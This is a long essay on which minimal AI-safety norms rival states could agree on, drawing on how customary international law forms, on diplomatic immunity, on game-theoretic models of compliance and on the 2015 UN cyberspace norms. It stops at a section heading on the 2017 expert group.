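# Minimal international norms for AI safety: what rival states could agree on

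## How states' practice becomes law, and what a minimal norm is

Minimal international norms for AI safety are rules of conduct that rival states could accept even while they disagree about rights, values and who should lead in AI. Candidates include warning other governments of a serious AI accident, sharing methods for testing powerful models, and ensuring that humans make any decision to launch nuclear weapons. States have no common parliament to pass laws, so whether any of these norms could become law depends on how international law forms.

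Only a few companies, in few countries, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are American. Most of their closest competitors, such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, are Chinese, and the best-known European one, Mistral, is French. People in most countries use models trained in California. Anyone can download the weights of an openly released model (the numbers a computer needs to run it) without going through a border check. An AI agent with internet access can reach a server on another continent as easily as a nearby one. So when a frontier developer runs a safety test badly, or a government fails to require one, the people harmed may live in a state that had no say in the testing.

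### Treaties, custom and non-binding norms

A treaty is a written agreement that binds only the states that join it. Customary international law is unwritten and forms when states follow a general practice and accept it as law. It then binds states generally, including those that have signed no treaty. Some of its rules, such as the protection of ambassadors, have lasted for centuries, largely because every state has envoys abroad who need the same protection. A non-binding norm is a stated expectation of conduct, often in a declaration or a UN resolution. A state that ignores one breaks no law but may damage its reputation or lose other states' cooperation.

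One of these can turn into another, and outer space is the usual example. On 13 December 1963 the UN General Assembly adopted, without a vote, its *Declaration of Legal Principles Governing the Activities of States* (1963), which dealt with conduct in space. Delegates had debated the draft eight days earlier, in a meeting recorded in the Assembly's *International co-operation in the peaceful uses of outer space* (1963). The French delegate supported the principles but said the text could only be a statement of intention, because legal obligations in the strict sense came only from international agreements. The Czechoslovak delegate would have preferred a more binding document, and wanted a treaty on help for cosmonauts and liability for damage.

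Both got much of what they asked for. States signed the Outer Space Treaty on 27 January 1967, and it entered into force that October, according to LegaCarta's entry for the *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States*. The preamble of *The 1967 Outer Space Treaty* (1967) cites the 1963 declaration by number. Half a century later, member states reiterated the importance of the 1963 principles in the UN General Assembly's *Declaration on the fiftieth anniversary of the Treaty on Principles*.

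The outer space declaration led to a treaty in just over three years when the leading powers wanted one, but this one case does not establish a general tendency. The Czechoslovak delegate credited the partial nuclear test ban treaty, signed earlier in the same year as the declaration, with clearing away the political obstacles to it, and such moments are uncommon. In *Governing Outer Space*, Sandler (2025) considers neither treaties nor custom a viable route to space law today, because competing national interests have stalled new treaties and attempts to build custom have not produced a coherent set of norms that states widely accept as binding.

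Treaties can also contribute to customary law. The International Law Commission is the UN body of lawyers that codifies international law, and its *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* (2018) describe three ways this happens. A treaty may write down an existing custom, settle the form of one that was still emerging when the negotiators met, or start a practice that states later accept as law independently of the treaty. In each case, the treaty's text is not enough to prove the custom, and there must also be evidence that states follow the practice and accept it as law.

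### Practice and opinio juris

Custom therefore has two elements, a general practice and states' acceptance of that practice as law. Lawyers call the second element opinio juris, the belief that a practice is legally required or permitted, and not merely convenient. The International Law Commission says that each element must be proved separately. Governments regularly roll out red carpets for visiting heads of state, for example, without believing that the law requires it.

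State practice includes what legislatures and courts do, what diplomats say, and deliberate inaction. It must be widespread, representative and consistent, though not perfectly so. A state that breaks a rule but defends its conduct as an exception the rule allows tends to confirm the rule. The conduct of companies does not count, although a government's reaction to it may. Other states must also know of the practice, so a government that quietly tests every powerful model before release contributes nothing to custom until other governments find out.

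Opinio juris is harder to identify, because states' behaviour alone does not show which rule is in force, or whether there is one. Brian Lepard, in a chapter of Bradley's collection *Custom's future* (2016), gives the example of states not arresting foreign ambassadors. This practice fits a rule that forbids all such arrests. It also fits a rule that allows arrest for certain crimes that no ambassador happens to commit. It even fits a rule that lets states arrest ambassadors whenever they like, since states may choose not to for the sake of good relations.

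In 1969, a dispute over the North Sea seabed showed how much proof this takes. Denmark and the Netherlands wanted to set their seabed boundaries with West Germany by equidistance, which places every point of the line equally far from the nearest points of the two coasts. Germany's coast curves inward, so this method would have left it with a small share. Germany had not ratified the 1958 Geneva Convention on the Continental Shelf, whose Article 6 contained the method, but its neighbours argued that equidistance bound it anyway as customary law.

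In its *North Sea Continental Shelf* judgment, the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, rejected every route by which the equidistance rule in Article 6 might have become customary law. The drafters had proposed the article hesitantly and partly as an experiment, so they were not recording or completing a custom. The convention also let states make reservations to Article 6, which it did not allow for articles that its drafters thought reflected general law. As for later practice, Denmark and the Netherlands could point to some fifteen boundaries based on equidistance. But over half the states concerned had joined the convention or soon would, and were presumably just applying it. The judges found "not a shred of evidence" that the others believed they were legally obliged to use equidistance, which a state may choose simply because it is convenient.

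According to the Commission, a practice is more likely to reflect acceptance as law when it places a heavy burden on a state or goes against its clear interests. This makes it harder to show that a rule has become law when its main merit is that every state gains from it. A state that warns its neighbours about AI accidents because it wants warnings in return supplies almost no evidence that it believes the law requires them. Governments can supply that evidence most clearly by stating expressly and publicly that the law requires the practice. Prohibitions raise a related difficulty, because abstention counts towards custom only where states are conscious of a duty to abstain. A state that has never built a certain kind of AI system may feel bound not to, or may simply lack the means or the wish to build one.

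If a practice can become law only once states believe it is law (opinio juris), then the first states to believe it are mistaken. Lepard proposes to solve this problem by redefining opinio juris as a general belief that it is desirable to have an authoritative legal rule on the matter, now or soon, and by treating practice as evidence of that belief. This would make custom much easier to create. The International Law Commission rejects the approach because a belief that something ought to be law is only an aspiration if practice does not support it, and because states and courts have not adopted theories that drop either practice or opinio juris. The problem is probably less serious than it seems, since one state can claim that the law allows or requires something, others go along or protest, and the conviction spreads or fails to spread through that exchange.

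### How fast custom forms, and who can stay out

Lepard compares the traditional picture of custom to an ocean liner, which is slow to get up to speed and slow to turn. English common law used to require that a local custom be older than anyone's memory, but international law has no such requirement. In 1969, when the Geneva Convention had been in force for less than five years, the International Court of Justice held that so short a period did not in itself prevent a customary rule from forming. The court did require that practice within that period be extensive and virtually uniform, and that it include the states whose interests the rule specially affects.

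The phrase "instant" custom comes from an article that the lawyer Bin Cheng published in 1965 about the General Assembly's resolutions on outer space. According to Mejía-Lemos (2015), in *Some considerations regarding “‘Instant’ International Customary Law”, fifty years later*, Cheng held that custom consists of opinio juris alone, that it can therefore form at once, and that a resolution might serve as evidence of it. He nevertheless concluded that these particular resolutions did not bind the member states. Mejía-Lemos argues that the real dispute is over the premise that practice is unnecessary, and finds that the actual practice of international law does not support that premise. This seems right. If practice is required, some time has to pass before custom forms, as the Commission also concludes.

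The 1963 declaration was about as strong a candidate for instant custom as a resolution could be, since no state voted against it. Yet France had said on the record a few days before that the declaration created no legal obligations. The Commission tells lawyers to look for such statements, along with a resolution's wording and the size of its majority, before they infer any legal belief from the resolution.

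Many governments have endorsed statements about AI safety, but their endorsement alone does not show that any AI safety rule is customary law. Showing that would require evidence that a representative range of states act in line with the rule and believe the law requires them to. A declaration can be part of the evidence for that belief, and a series of declarations can show the belief developing over time. But a declaration that avoids legal language or describes its commitments as voluntary is evidence against it.

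A state can exempt itself from an emerging customary rule by becoming a persistent objector. To do so, it must object while the rule is still forming, express the objection clearly to other states, and maintain it afterwards. The exemption lasts only as long as the objection, and a state that first objects after the rule exists has no right to opt out. The Commission leaves open how this works for peremptory norms, the small class of rules from which international law allows no departure.

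If enough states object, the rule never forms. For frontier AI, a firm objection from either the United States or China might be enough to prevent a general practice, rather than only exempting the objector. Any assessment of general practice has to consider the states most involved in the activity or most likely to be concerned with the rule, and the Commission adds that this does not depend on how powerful they are. The United States and China would qualify on almost any reading, because the developers are there. Countries exposed to the harm also have a claim to be included.

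### What makes a norm minimal

A minimal norm is a rule that states can adopt without first settling a contested right or value, meaning one whose existence, content or enforcement they dispute. The definition concerns the rule's content and leaves its legal form open, so a minimal norm may be part of a treaty, a custom or a non-binding declaration.

A minimal norm is one that states can follow without settling their disputes, even if it contains many detailed duties. A single obligation can fail this test if it depends entirely on a disputed entitlement. In the *Asylum* case of 1950, Colombia claimed that a state sheltering a fugitive in its embassy may decide for itself, with binding effect on the host country, whether his offence was political. The International Court of Justice found the practice on this point so contradictory, and so mixed up with political expediency, that it could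 identify no custom. The international regulations for preventing collisions at sea are long and exact, but they don't depend on political agreement. Two power-driven ships that meet head-on must each turn to starboard, and a captain can obey without any view about the other ship's government. Similarly, governments on both sides of the Cold War needed radio frequencies for space communication. According to the General Assembly's record, a conference of the International Telecommunication Union agreed in October 1963 on the bands and on procedures for using them.

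Minimal norms need not be vague. Governments sign vague texts because each can read its own view into them, but the disagreement returns when someone has to apply the wording. In 1963 the Australian delegate, agreeing with India, pointed out that the space declaration had a principle on potentially harmful experiments but no procedures for complying with it. Vagueness can also stop a rule from becoming law. The International Court of Justice doubted that Article 6 could generate customary law, partly because the meaning of its exception for "special circumstances" was still in serious dispute. A duty to develop AI "responsibly" would have the same defect. States could avoid it by agreeing to call a named office within three days of a defined type of accident, though they might refuse that duty for other reasons.

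Rules vary in how free they are of disputed values. Even a table of radio frequencies settles who gets how much of a scarce resource. A rule that is largely free of disputed values may still be useless, or states may break it as soon as they are tempted to. Four questions help to sort the candidate norms. Does each state gain if the others keep the rule? Can states adopt it without settling a disputed value? Would they notice a breach? How much does a state lose if it keeps the rule while another cheats?

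The last of these separates rules that otherwise look alike. Lepard treats the rule for ships as the answer to a coordination problem, because a captain who turns the wrong way endangers his own vessel and so gains little by cheating. In a prisoner's dilemma, each state does best by cheating while the others comply, but if all cheat, all end up worse off than if all had complied. Lepard thinks states in that position need a clear and stable rule backed by sanctions. An arrangement to exchange accident warnings is probably closer to the rule for ships, although a government may be tempted to hide accidents that embarrass it. An agreement to forgo a militarily useful AI capability is much more like the prisoner's dilemma, because a state that honours it while a rival secretly cheats could lose a great deal.

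## Diplomatic immunity and human-rights exceptions: which customary rules last

Governments were protecting each other's messengers long before anyone wrote of international law, and almost every government accepts the protection of envoys today. Since the 1990s, some courts and many scholars have pressed for a rule that would strip immunity before foreign courts from states and officials accused of grave human-rights abuses, but few governments have backed it. Custom generally lasts when it eases dealings between states and fails when it asserts a disputed right, though some customary rules that eased dealings have collapsed and some human-rights rules are among the firmest in international law.

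### The protection of envoys

Rulers protect envoys because ending a war requires sending someone to talk, and nobody will go if the other side is likely to kill him. According to Herodotus, Athens and Sparta both killed the heralds whom Darius of Persia had sent to demand their submission. The Spartans later sent two volunteers to Darius's son Xerxes to be executed in atonement. Xerxes let them go because he did not want to do what he blamed the Spartans for.

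Italian states began keeping permanent ambassadors at each other's courts in the fifteenth century, and the practice spread across Europe. Resident ambassadors ran up debts and got into disputes with local people, so they needed more than protection from being killed. In 1708 bailiffs in London seized the Russian ambassador, Andrei Matveev, over unpaid debts. Peter the Great wanted the culprits put to death, but Queen Anne instead apologised and Parliament passed an act that made such arrests void.

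The Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, which almost every state has joined, put the custom in writing in 1961. The host state may not arrest a diplomat or try him for a crime, and its police may not enter the embassy without consent. But the host can declare a diplomat unwelcome at any time, without proof, a judge's approval or stated reasons, and his government must then recall him.

The Tehran hostage crisis severely tested diplomatic immunity. On 4 November 1979 militants overran the United States embassy and took its staff hostage. In *United States Diplomatic and Consular Staff in Tehran* (1980), the International Court of Justice found that the militants had not acted for the Iranian state when they stormed the building, but that Iran had broken the law by failing to protect it. The court also found that the hostage-taking became Iran's own act once Ayatollah Khomeini endorsed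 the occupation and the authorities kept it going. It held by thirteen votes to two that Iran had violated its obligations, and unanimously that Iran must free the hostages.

Iran did not appear in court, but wrote that the hostages were a marginal part of a larger problem, a quarter of a century of American interference in its affairs. The judges answered that diplomatic law already provides for such a complaint. A government that thinks an embassy is full of spies can expel them or break off relations, but it cannot lock them up. The court could therefore rule on the hostages without deciding whether Iran was right about the previous twenty-five years.

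The judgment did not free anyone. The last fifty-two hostages went home in January 1981, after 444 days, under an Algerian-brokered deal that covered Iran's frozen assets. Still, Iran failed to persuade other governments to support the seizure. A month after the attack, the UN Security Council, including the Soviet Union, had called unanimously for the hostages' release.

In 1984, someone inside the Libyan embassy in London fired on demonstrators and killed a police officer, Yvonne Fletcher. Police surrounded the building for eleven days. The British government then broke off relations with Libya and let everyone inside leave the country, including, presumably, the killer. Because complying with diplomatic immunity was difficult and unpopular, the decision counts as evidence of respect for the law. But fear of what Libya might do to British diplomats in Tripoli and the thousands of other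 British citizens in Libya would explain it just as well.

### Immunity in human-rights cases

States have an immunity separate from that of their diplomats. The courts of one country ordinarily may not hear cases against the government of another. This immunity was once nearly absolute. As governments went into shipping and trade, the firms that dealt with them wanted to be able to sue over unpaid bills, and courts began to make an exception for commercial activity. The US State Department adopted the exception in 1952, and Britain enacted it in 1978. Communist governments resisted it for decades, but it is now standard law.

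By the late 1990s an exception for human-rights abuses looked possible too. Ingrid Wuerth's *International Law in the Post-Human Rights Era* (2017) traces its rise and fall. In 1999 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, denied immunity to Augusto Pinochet, the former dictator of Chile, whom Spain wanted to try for torture, though the British government eventually sent him home on health grounds. In 2001 the European Court of Human Rights upheld Kuwait's immunity in a torture case, but only by nine votes to eight. The dissenters reasoned that the ban on torture is a peremptory norm and therefore outranks ordinary rules such as immunity.

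The International Court of Justice took a different view in *Arrest Warrant* (2002). The Democratic Republic of the Congo complained that a Belgian judge had issued a warrant for its serving foreign minister, Abdulaye Yerodia Ndombasi, over speeches that allegedly incited massacres. Belgium relied on universal jurisdiction, the doctrine that any state may try certain grave crimes wherever they took place. The court found no customary exception that would let national courts try a serving foreign minister for war crimes or crimes against humanity, and held by thirteen votes to three that Belgium had violated Yerodia's immunity. The judges said that a foreign minister has to travel to do the job, and cannot do so if any country on the route might arrest him. They added that immunity did not put him beyond prosecution, because his own country could still try him or waive his immunity, and some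 international courts could have jurisdiction.

In the *Ferrini* case, Italy's courts then allowed a civil claim against Germany itself over forced labour during the Second World War. Germany, which did not deny the crimes, sued Italy before the International Court of Justice and won by twelve votes to three in *Jurisdictional Immunities of the State* (*Germany v. Italy*, 2012). The court held that immunity determines only whether a foreign court may hear a case, not whether the conduct was lawful, so the peremptory norm and the rule of immunity do not conflict. It found almost no state practice outside Italy supporting the exception.

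Wuerth argues that the same thing happened to other doctrines meant to let outsiders enforce human rights against a government: universal jurisdiction, a right to democracy, a right of oppressed peoples to secede, and the use of force to stop atrocities. She finds that states never widely adopted any of these doctrines and used them selectively if at all, and that the result was friction.

Her evidence of selective enforcement is persuasive. Prosecutors or legislatures stopped case after case against Chinese nationals over abuses in Tibet and against the Falun Gong. A German case against the former US defence secretary Donald Rumsfeld and Spanish cases over Guantanamo also failed. Defendants from weaker states fared worse, and the African Union protested that foreign judges were abusing universal jurisdiction to pursue African leaders. US courts heard claims about abuses in other countries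 until objections from seven governments, including Canada, Germany and Britain, helped persuade the Supreme Court to restrict such claims.

Secession has been little more successful. Wuerth counts twenty-nine movements since 1945 that held territory and governed a population for at least two years against the home state's will. Of these, only Bangladesh, Eritrea and South Sudan eventually won recognition from the state they had left.

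Wuerth also argues that these efforts damaged the rest of international law. Russia cited NATO's bombing of Serbia over Kosovo to justify its own use of force in Georgia and Ukraine. Russia and China let the Security Council authorise force in Libya in 2011, but after the operation ended in the overthrow of the government, they blocked any similar resolution on Syria. She also proposes a "broken windows" effect, by analogy with the theory that visible petty disorder encourages serious crime. If states constantly break human-rights law without consequence, promises under international law become less credible, and states must spend more on monitoring before they can trust each other on anything else.

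This part is harder to accept. Russia might well have found another pretext. A state's reputation may also be specific to a subject, so a government known to mistreat prisoners could still be a reliable trading partner. Wuerth raises that objection herself and calls the matter an empirical question without a definitive answer. Votes on human rights divide the UN General Assembly more sharply than votes on disarmament or the Middle East, but she notes that this does not show that states would cooperate better if they dropped the subject.

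The human-rights exception has also persisted. In 2017 the International Law Commission provisionally adopted a draft article that would remove officials' immunity for official acts when the charge is genocide, torture or certain other grave crimes. The Commission rarely needs to vote, but it adopted this article by twenty-one votes to eight, with one abstention. In January 2022 a court in Koblenz convicted a former Syrian intelligence officer of crimes against humanity. In 2021 a court in Seoul ordered Japan to compensate women whom its army had forced into wartime brothels, and Japan refused to recognise the ruling. Germany took Italy back to the International Court of Justice in 2022 because Italian courts were still hearing claims. The exception has thus gained acceptance against former and lower-ranking officials, but its use against states has caused the sort of quarrel that Wuerth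 describes.

The commercial exception limited the same immunity and won general acceptance, though this took decades. A government that loses a commercial case has to pay money, but it gains from the exception because foreign firms are more willing to lend to it or trade with it. A human-rights exception exposes governments to condemnation by foreign judges and gives them little in return. The commercial exception was a cooperation-facilitating rule, meaning one that lets states deal with each other and benefits each of them if the others keep it.

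### Goldsmith and Posner's four explanations

In *A Theory of Customary International Law* (1999), the American law professors Jack Goldsmith and Eric Posner argued that states do what suits them and that custom has little to do with it. They held that four kinds of situation account for the behaviour that lawyers call custom. An example of such behaviour is when two countries at war leave each other's coastal fishing boats alone.

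- **Coincidence of interest.** The boats are worth less than the trouble of seizing them. Each navy would ignore them whatever the other did.
- **Coercion.** One country would like to seize the boats, but the other is much stronger and threatens to punish it.
- **Coordination.** Each country wants to act in whatever way matches the other. They may need to settle on the same line at sea to separate fishing grounds from the war zone, for example, and care much less about where exactly it runs.
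- **A repeated prisoner's dilemma.** Each would gain by seizing boats while its own remained safe, but both prefer mutual restraint to mutual seizure. They hold back because they expect retaliation.

A legal rule adds nothing in the first two situations, though it may describe a real pattern of cooperation in the other two. Goldsmith and Posner thought such cooperation arises between pairs of states, and that the conditions for it among many states at once are usually unrealistic. An apparently universal custom would then be a collection of separate bargains and accidents, and states would not be following it out of a sense of legal obligation.

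Goldsmith and Posner tested this on diplomatic immunity, which they thought rested largely on reciprocity between pairs of states, and on two bodies of maritime law, including the rule that enemy cargo on a neutral ship may not be seized unless it is contraband, such as weapons. European powers wrote that rule into the Declaration of Paris in 1856, and the United States, which did not join, said it would respect the rule in the Civil War. Goldsmith and Posner concluded that states at war followed it mainly when they had little to gain from seizing the cargo, or when the neutral country was strong enough to retaliate. The First World War fits their account. Britain kept lengthening its list of contraband, and in 1915 moved to stop nearly all of Germany's seaborne trade.

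Their other maritime case was the three-mile limit, which textbooks long gave as the width of sea a coastal state controls, though states never followed it uniformly. Norway and Sweden claimed four miles and Spain claimed six. The United States was a leading supporter of three miles, but from the 1790s its customs laws let officers board ships up to twelve miles out. Goldsmith and Posner suspected that the foreign governments that did respect the limit had no reason to go further or feared the British navy.

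The maritime evidence seriously weakens the claim that states follow custom because it is custom. It also counts against a simple contrast between rules that help states cooperate and contested rights. Protecting neutral trade clearly made dealings between states easier, yet the rule broke down once a major power was fighting for its survival. The evidence cannot show that law never matters, since a government may have several motives at once. A fair test would also have to include rules that never formed. For example, in *The Customary International Law Game* (2005), a reply to Goldsmith and Posner, the economist Norman and the international lawyer Trachtman ask why there is no customary duty to extradite criminals.

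### The repeated game with numbers

The prisoner's dilemma shows what cooperation depends on. Suppose two states, A and B, can each comply with a rule or cheat. The payoffs below are invented for illustration, with state A's listed first.

| | B complies | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **A complies** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A cheats** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the states meet only once, A should cheat, because it gets 5 instead of 3 if B complies and 1 instead of 0 if B cheats. B reasons the same way, so each gets 1 when both could have had 3.

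Now suppose two states meet repeatedly, with no known last round. Each complies until the other cheats, then cheats forever, a strategy game theorists call a grim trigger. A state's discount factor, δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much it cares about the future. With δ = 0.5, a gain in the next round is worth half as much as the same gain now.

A state that always complies gets 3 + 3δ + 3δ² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − δ). A state that cheats gets 5 once and 1 in every later round, or 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Complying is at least as good when

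δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

The numerator is what a state gains immediately by cheating, and the denominator is the difference between its payoff from successful cheating and its payoff after the rule breaks down. If the payoff from cheating alone rises from 5 to 9, the threshold becomes (9 − 3)/(9 − 1) = 0.75. Two states with a discount factor of 0.6 would now cheat where they previously complied, even though they are as patient as before and value the rule just as much. Neutral shipping in 1915 roughly fits this pattern.

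Delay in detecting a breach has a similar effect. If B needs two rounds to notice, A collects 5 twice before the punishment starts, and δ² must now be at least 0.5. The threshold for δ rises to about 0.71. With a delay of four rounds, the threshold is about 0.84.

A grim trigger is also a strange foreign policy, since a single breach makes both states lose forever. After a while they would surely want to talk, and a state that expects to talk its way back has less reason to comply. Norman and Trachtman therefore prefer penance, a strategy in which the offender must comply for a period while the other state cheats against it, after which both return to compliance. With the payoffs in the table and one round of penance, a state that cheats gets 5 and then 0 instead of 3 and 3, so δ must be at least two-thirds. Because the punishment is milder, the states have to be more patient. The law of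 countermeasures is broadly similar. A state that suffers a breach may respond with measures that would otherwise be unlawful, but only in proportion to the injury, and only to make the offender stop and repair the harm.

None of this arithmetic is necessary in a pure coordination game, such as choosing the radio frequency on which ships in distress call for help. If a ship and a coastguard use the same frequency, they might get a payoff of 3 each, and if they use different ones, they both get 0. Nobody gains by deviating, so even a state with a discount factor of zero, which cares nothing for the future, will comply. States only have to find out which frequency the others use.

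Many rules lie somewhere between the two games. European ambassadors used to quarrel over who should go first in processions, because the order implied a ranking of their kings. In 1661 the retinues of the French and Spanish ambassadors fought over it in the streets of London, and several men died. The Congress of Vienna settled the matter in 1815 by ranking ambassadors of the same class by the date they officially announced their arrival, and the 1961 convention uses much the same method. Each king would still have preferred to come first, but governments could accept this minimal norm because ranking by date insulted nobody and left open which monarch was greater.

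### The replies to Goldsmith and Posner

Mark Chinen, in *Game Theory and Customary International Law* (2001), questioned how far models of this kind can explain what states do. In the Libyan case of 1984, Britain's restraint could have come from reciprocity or respect for law, and one can draw up a payoff table to fit either. Goldsmith and Posner need to know what governments wanted before they can say which game those governments were playing, and often the only evidence of that is what the governments did.

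Norman and Trachtman agree with Goldsmith and Posner that states act out of self-interest, but argue that law can still affect what states do. Goldsmith and Posner treat self-interest and law as rival motives, so that any behaviour that serves a state's interests cannot be due to law. Norman and Trachtman reply that a legal rule can change what is in a state's interests. The rule defines what counts as a breach and how governments may respond, and a state that breaks it also puts at risk its standing under other rules it relies on. On Norman and Trachtman's view, acceptance as law (opinio juris) means that states intend a rule to have these consequences, and it no longer requires them to act against their own preferences.

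Norman and Trachtman also dispute that cooperation has to be between pairs of states. Economists who study cartels have long known that several firms can keep prices high without an enforceable contract, and often without being able to talk openly. States are better placed because they can negotiate in public and deal with each other on many subjects. The number of states whose cooperation matters may also be small. They quote the lawyer Oscar Schachter's remark that three or four states with navies made most of the law of the sea.

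Whether a customary rule lasts depends heavily on how the incentive to comply changes as more states comply. In a shared fishery, a state that cheats catches more when the others hold back, so the temptation to cheat grows with the number of states complying. A technical standard has the opposite effect because each new user makes it more useful to the rest. Norman and Trachtman list eight conditions that affect compliance, including the number of states, the information they have, their patience, and how often they meet. They present their model as a source of hypotheses and offer no statistical evidence. The model is enough to answer the claim that custom among many states is implausible in theory, but it does not show how often such custom has changed what a government did.

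Courts in powerful states routinely grant immunity to weak ones. Reciprocity explains this badly, because if an American court denies immunity to a small country, that country can seldom retaliate in any way that matters. In *Precedent, Compliance, and Change in Customary International Law* (2014), Pierre-Hugues Verdier and Erik Voeten explain it by precedent. A state that breaks a customary rule it values may lead others to break it too, until the rule is gone. It may therefore comply even when the victim is too weak to retaliate.

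This seems the most useful of the replies, because it applies to custom in particular and not just to cooperation in general. It also better explains Britain's decision in 1984. Britain has embassies all over the world, and a police raid on the Libyan building would have given every host government an argument for raiding a British one. But precedent protects only rules that influential states want to keep, since a state that wants a rule to collapse has a reason to break it openly.

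### Genocide and torture

The bans on genocide and torture are firmly accepted as peremptory norms of international law, but reciprocity does not explain why states keep them. A government that tortures its own citizens usually does little material harm to its neighbours, and they cannot sensibly retaliate by torturing their own citizens. In the same year as *Germany v. Italy*, the International Court of Justice confirmed in a case between Belgium and Senegal that the prohibition of torture is part of customary international law. Governments condemn torture in treaties, constitutions and UN resolutions, and those that practise it almost always deny doing so.

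States do practise torture, however. Wuerth cites an estimate that it occurs in more than 90 per cent of countries and is widespread in more than half. About a fifth of the states in the Convention against Torture had never filed a required report. She concludes that lawyers now base customary law on what states say, even when states act quite differently. She notes that this gap leads Jutta Brunnée and Stephen Toope to doubt that the ban is a legal norm.

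Even when governments secretly break a ban, their opponents can still invoke it, and most lawyers regard the governments' denials as support for the rule. But a rule can be firmly accepted as law without being well kept, though diplomatic immunity is both. States agree that torture is prohibited but disagree about who may enforce the prohibition. The dispute in *Arrest Warrant* and *Germany v. Italy* was also about enforcement, as neither the Congo nor Germany argued that atrocities were legal.

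Decolonisation is a more awkward case for the view that contested rights make bad custom. Colonial powers resisted their subjects' claim to a right of self-determination, yet Wuerth herself describes that right as well settled today. It became law because dozens of new states wanted it and the empires gave way. A contested right can therefore become custom if enough states come to support it, but that gives little guidance to rivals who have to agree while they are still in dispute.

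Immunity is also not neutral. In the case of the forced labourers in Italy, the rule favoured the state that had wronged them. Governments can accept immunity without agreeing about human rights, but doing so leaves existing inequalities of power and past injuries as they are. The same objection can be made to minimal norms in general.

### Where the four questions come from

The four questions for sorting candidate norms are assembled here from this literature, and none of these writers poses them as a set.

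*Does each state gain if the others keep the rule?* This gain is the difference between 3 and 1 in the table. Without it, states have nothing to protect by complying, and only coercion or conviction can sustain the rule. Every government that sends diplomats gains from their safety. Outside governments gain much less from a ban on torture in another country's prisons, which helps explain why they rarely make sacrifices to enforce it.

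*Can states adopt the rule without settling a disputed value?* This question comes from Wuerth's account of enforcement. Game theory does not raise it, because the payoffs in a game are already fixed and everyone agrees on what counts as cheating. Belgium saw its warrant as a prosecution for grave crimes, while the Congo saw it as an attack on its sovereignty. Two states that describe the same act so differently cannot easily reward compliance or punish breach.

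Norman and Trachtman's conditions include information about whether a breach has occurred. A government learns of its ambassador's arrest within hours, but torture in a secret prison may go unproved for years, and by then the officials responsible may have left office.

The payoff to a state that complies while its rival cheats, 0 in the table, does not affect the grim-trigger threshold, but it matters when a state is unsure of its rival. Take a state with a discount factor of 0.75 whose rival will either comply for as long as the state does or cheat from the start. Against the first kind of rival, complying is worth 12 and cheating is worth 8, a difference of 4. Against the second, a state that complies loses 1 in the opening round, because it gets 0 instead of 1. It should therefore comply if it sees at least a 20 per cent chance that the rival is of the first kind. If the payoff to a lone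 complier drops from 0 to −15, the opening-round loss rises to 16, and the state needs to be at least 80 per cent confident.

The four questions leave out some of Norman and Trachtman's conditions. Patience and frequency of contact depend mostly on the states and their relationship, so they do little to distinguish between candidate rules that the same governments are considering. Leaving out the cheat's own gain is harder to defend, given what happens when it rises from 5 to 9. Between rivals, that gain tends to go together with the loss to the state that complied, because one side's advantage endangers the other. But when a state could gain a lot from a breach that harms others very little, the temptation to cheat also has to be weighed.

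## The eleven United Nations norms for cyberspace

In June 2015, officials from twenty governments, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on eleven non-binding norms for how states should behave in cyberspace. These norms are the closest precedent for what rival states might agree about AI safety, because they concern a digital technology that private companies mostly build and run, and the governments that accepted them were already breaking into each other's networks. States have since had more than ten years to follow or break them.

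### The experts and their list

Russia first raised the subject at the UN General Assembly in 1998. Since 2004 the Assembly has sent it to a series of Groups of Governmental Experts, small committees that adopt a report only if every member agrees. The fourth group met for four weeks between July 2014 and June 2015. Besides the three powers, its members included Britain, France, Germany, Israel, Brazil, Egypt and Kenya. Most of the experts were diplomats, but Pakistan sent an official from its military headquarters and Mexico sent one from its federal police.

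The United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts on Developments in the Field* (2015) sets out the norms, lettered from (a) to (k). They are sorted by kind below.

| Kind | What states should do |
|---|---|
| Restraint | Not damage critical infrastructure or impair its services to the public, contrary to international law (f). Not harm another state's emergency response teams, or use their own for attacks (k). |
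| Territory | Not knowingly let anyone use their territory for internationally wrongful cyber acts (c). |
| Assistance | Respond to appropriate requests for help when an attack hits another state's critical infrastructure (h). Cooperate against criminal and terrorist use (d) and against harmful practices generally (a). |
| Secure products and networks | Protect their own critical infrastructure (g). Keep the supply chain sound and try to stop malicious tools from spreading (i). Encourage responsible reporting of vulnerabilities (j). |
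| Caution | Consider all relevant information about an incident, including how hard it is to identify the culprit (b). |
| Rights | Respect human rights online, including privacy and free expression (e). |

Critical infrastructure means systems that a society cannot do without, such as power grids, water supplies and hospitals. Each state decides which of its own systems qualify. Norm (f) covers only activity that already breaks a state's obligations under international law, so a state that obeys existing law cannot breach it. The experts added that they did not intend the norms to rule out anything that international law permits. Norm (f) also covers only damage and disruption, so a government that breaks into a power company's network and waits there probably does not breach it.

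Emergency response teams contain cyberattacks and get systems running again. Norm (k) protects them roughly as the laws of war protect medics, on the similar condition that they take no part in attacks.

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that can let an intruder in. A government that finds one can either tell the manufacturer, who can then repair everyone's copy, or keep it secret for its own spies to use. Under norm (j), states should encourage reporting of vulnerabilities and share remedies, but the norm does not clearly prohibit them from keeping some flaws secret.

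Norm (c) applies when hackers attack one country through servers in another. The United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts on Advancing Responsible State Behaviour* (2021) later explained what the norm involves. The victim should notify the state the attack is coming from. That state should acknowledge the message, which does not count as an admission, and take reasonable steps within its capacity to end the activity. It need not monitor everything on its networks, and the fact that an attack came from its territory does not by itself make it responsible. Whether the law of due diligence already requires this much is disputed.

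The human-rights norm seems out of place on a list that China, Russia, Belarus and Egypt accepted. But it refers to resolutions that UN bodies had already adopted, so no government had to concede anything new. The eleven norms were therefore not all minimal, and rival states can evidently endorse a contested right when they give up nothing by doing so.

The General Assembly welcomed the experts' report without a vote and called on all states to be guided by it, according to Kastelic's *Rules, norms and principles of responsible State behaviour* (2026). This extended the norms, at least on paper, from twenty states to the whole UN membership.

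### Why the 2017 group failed

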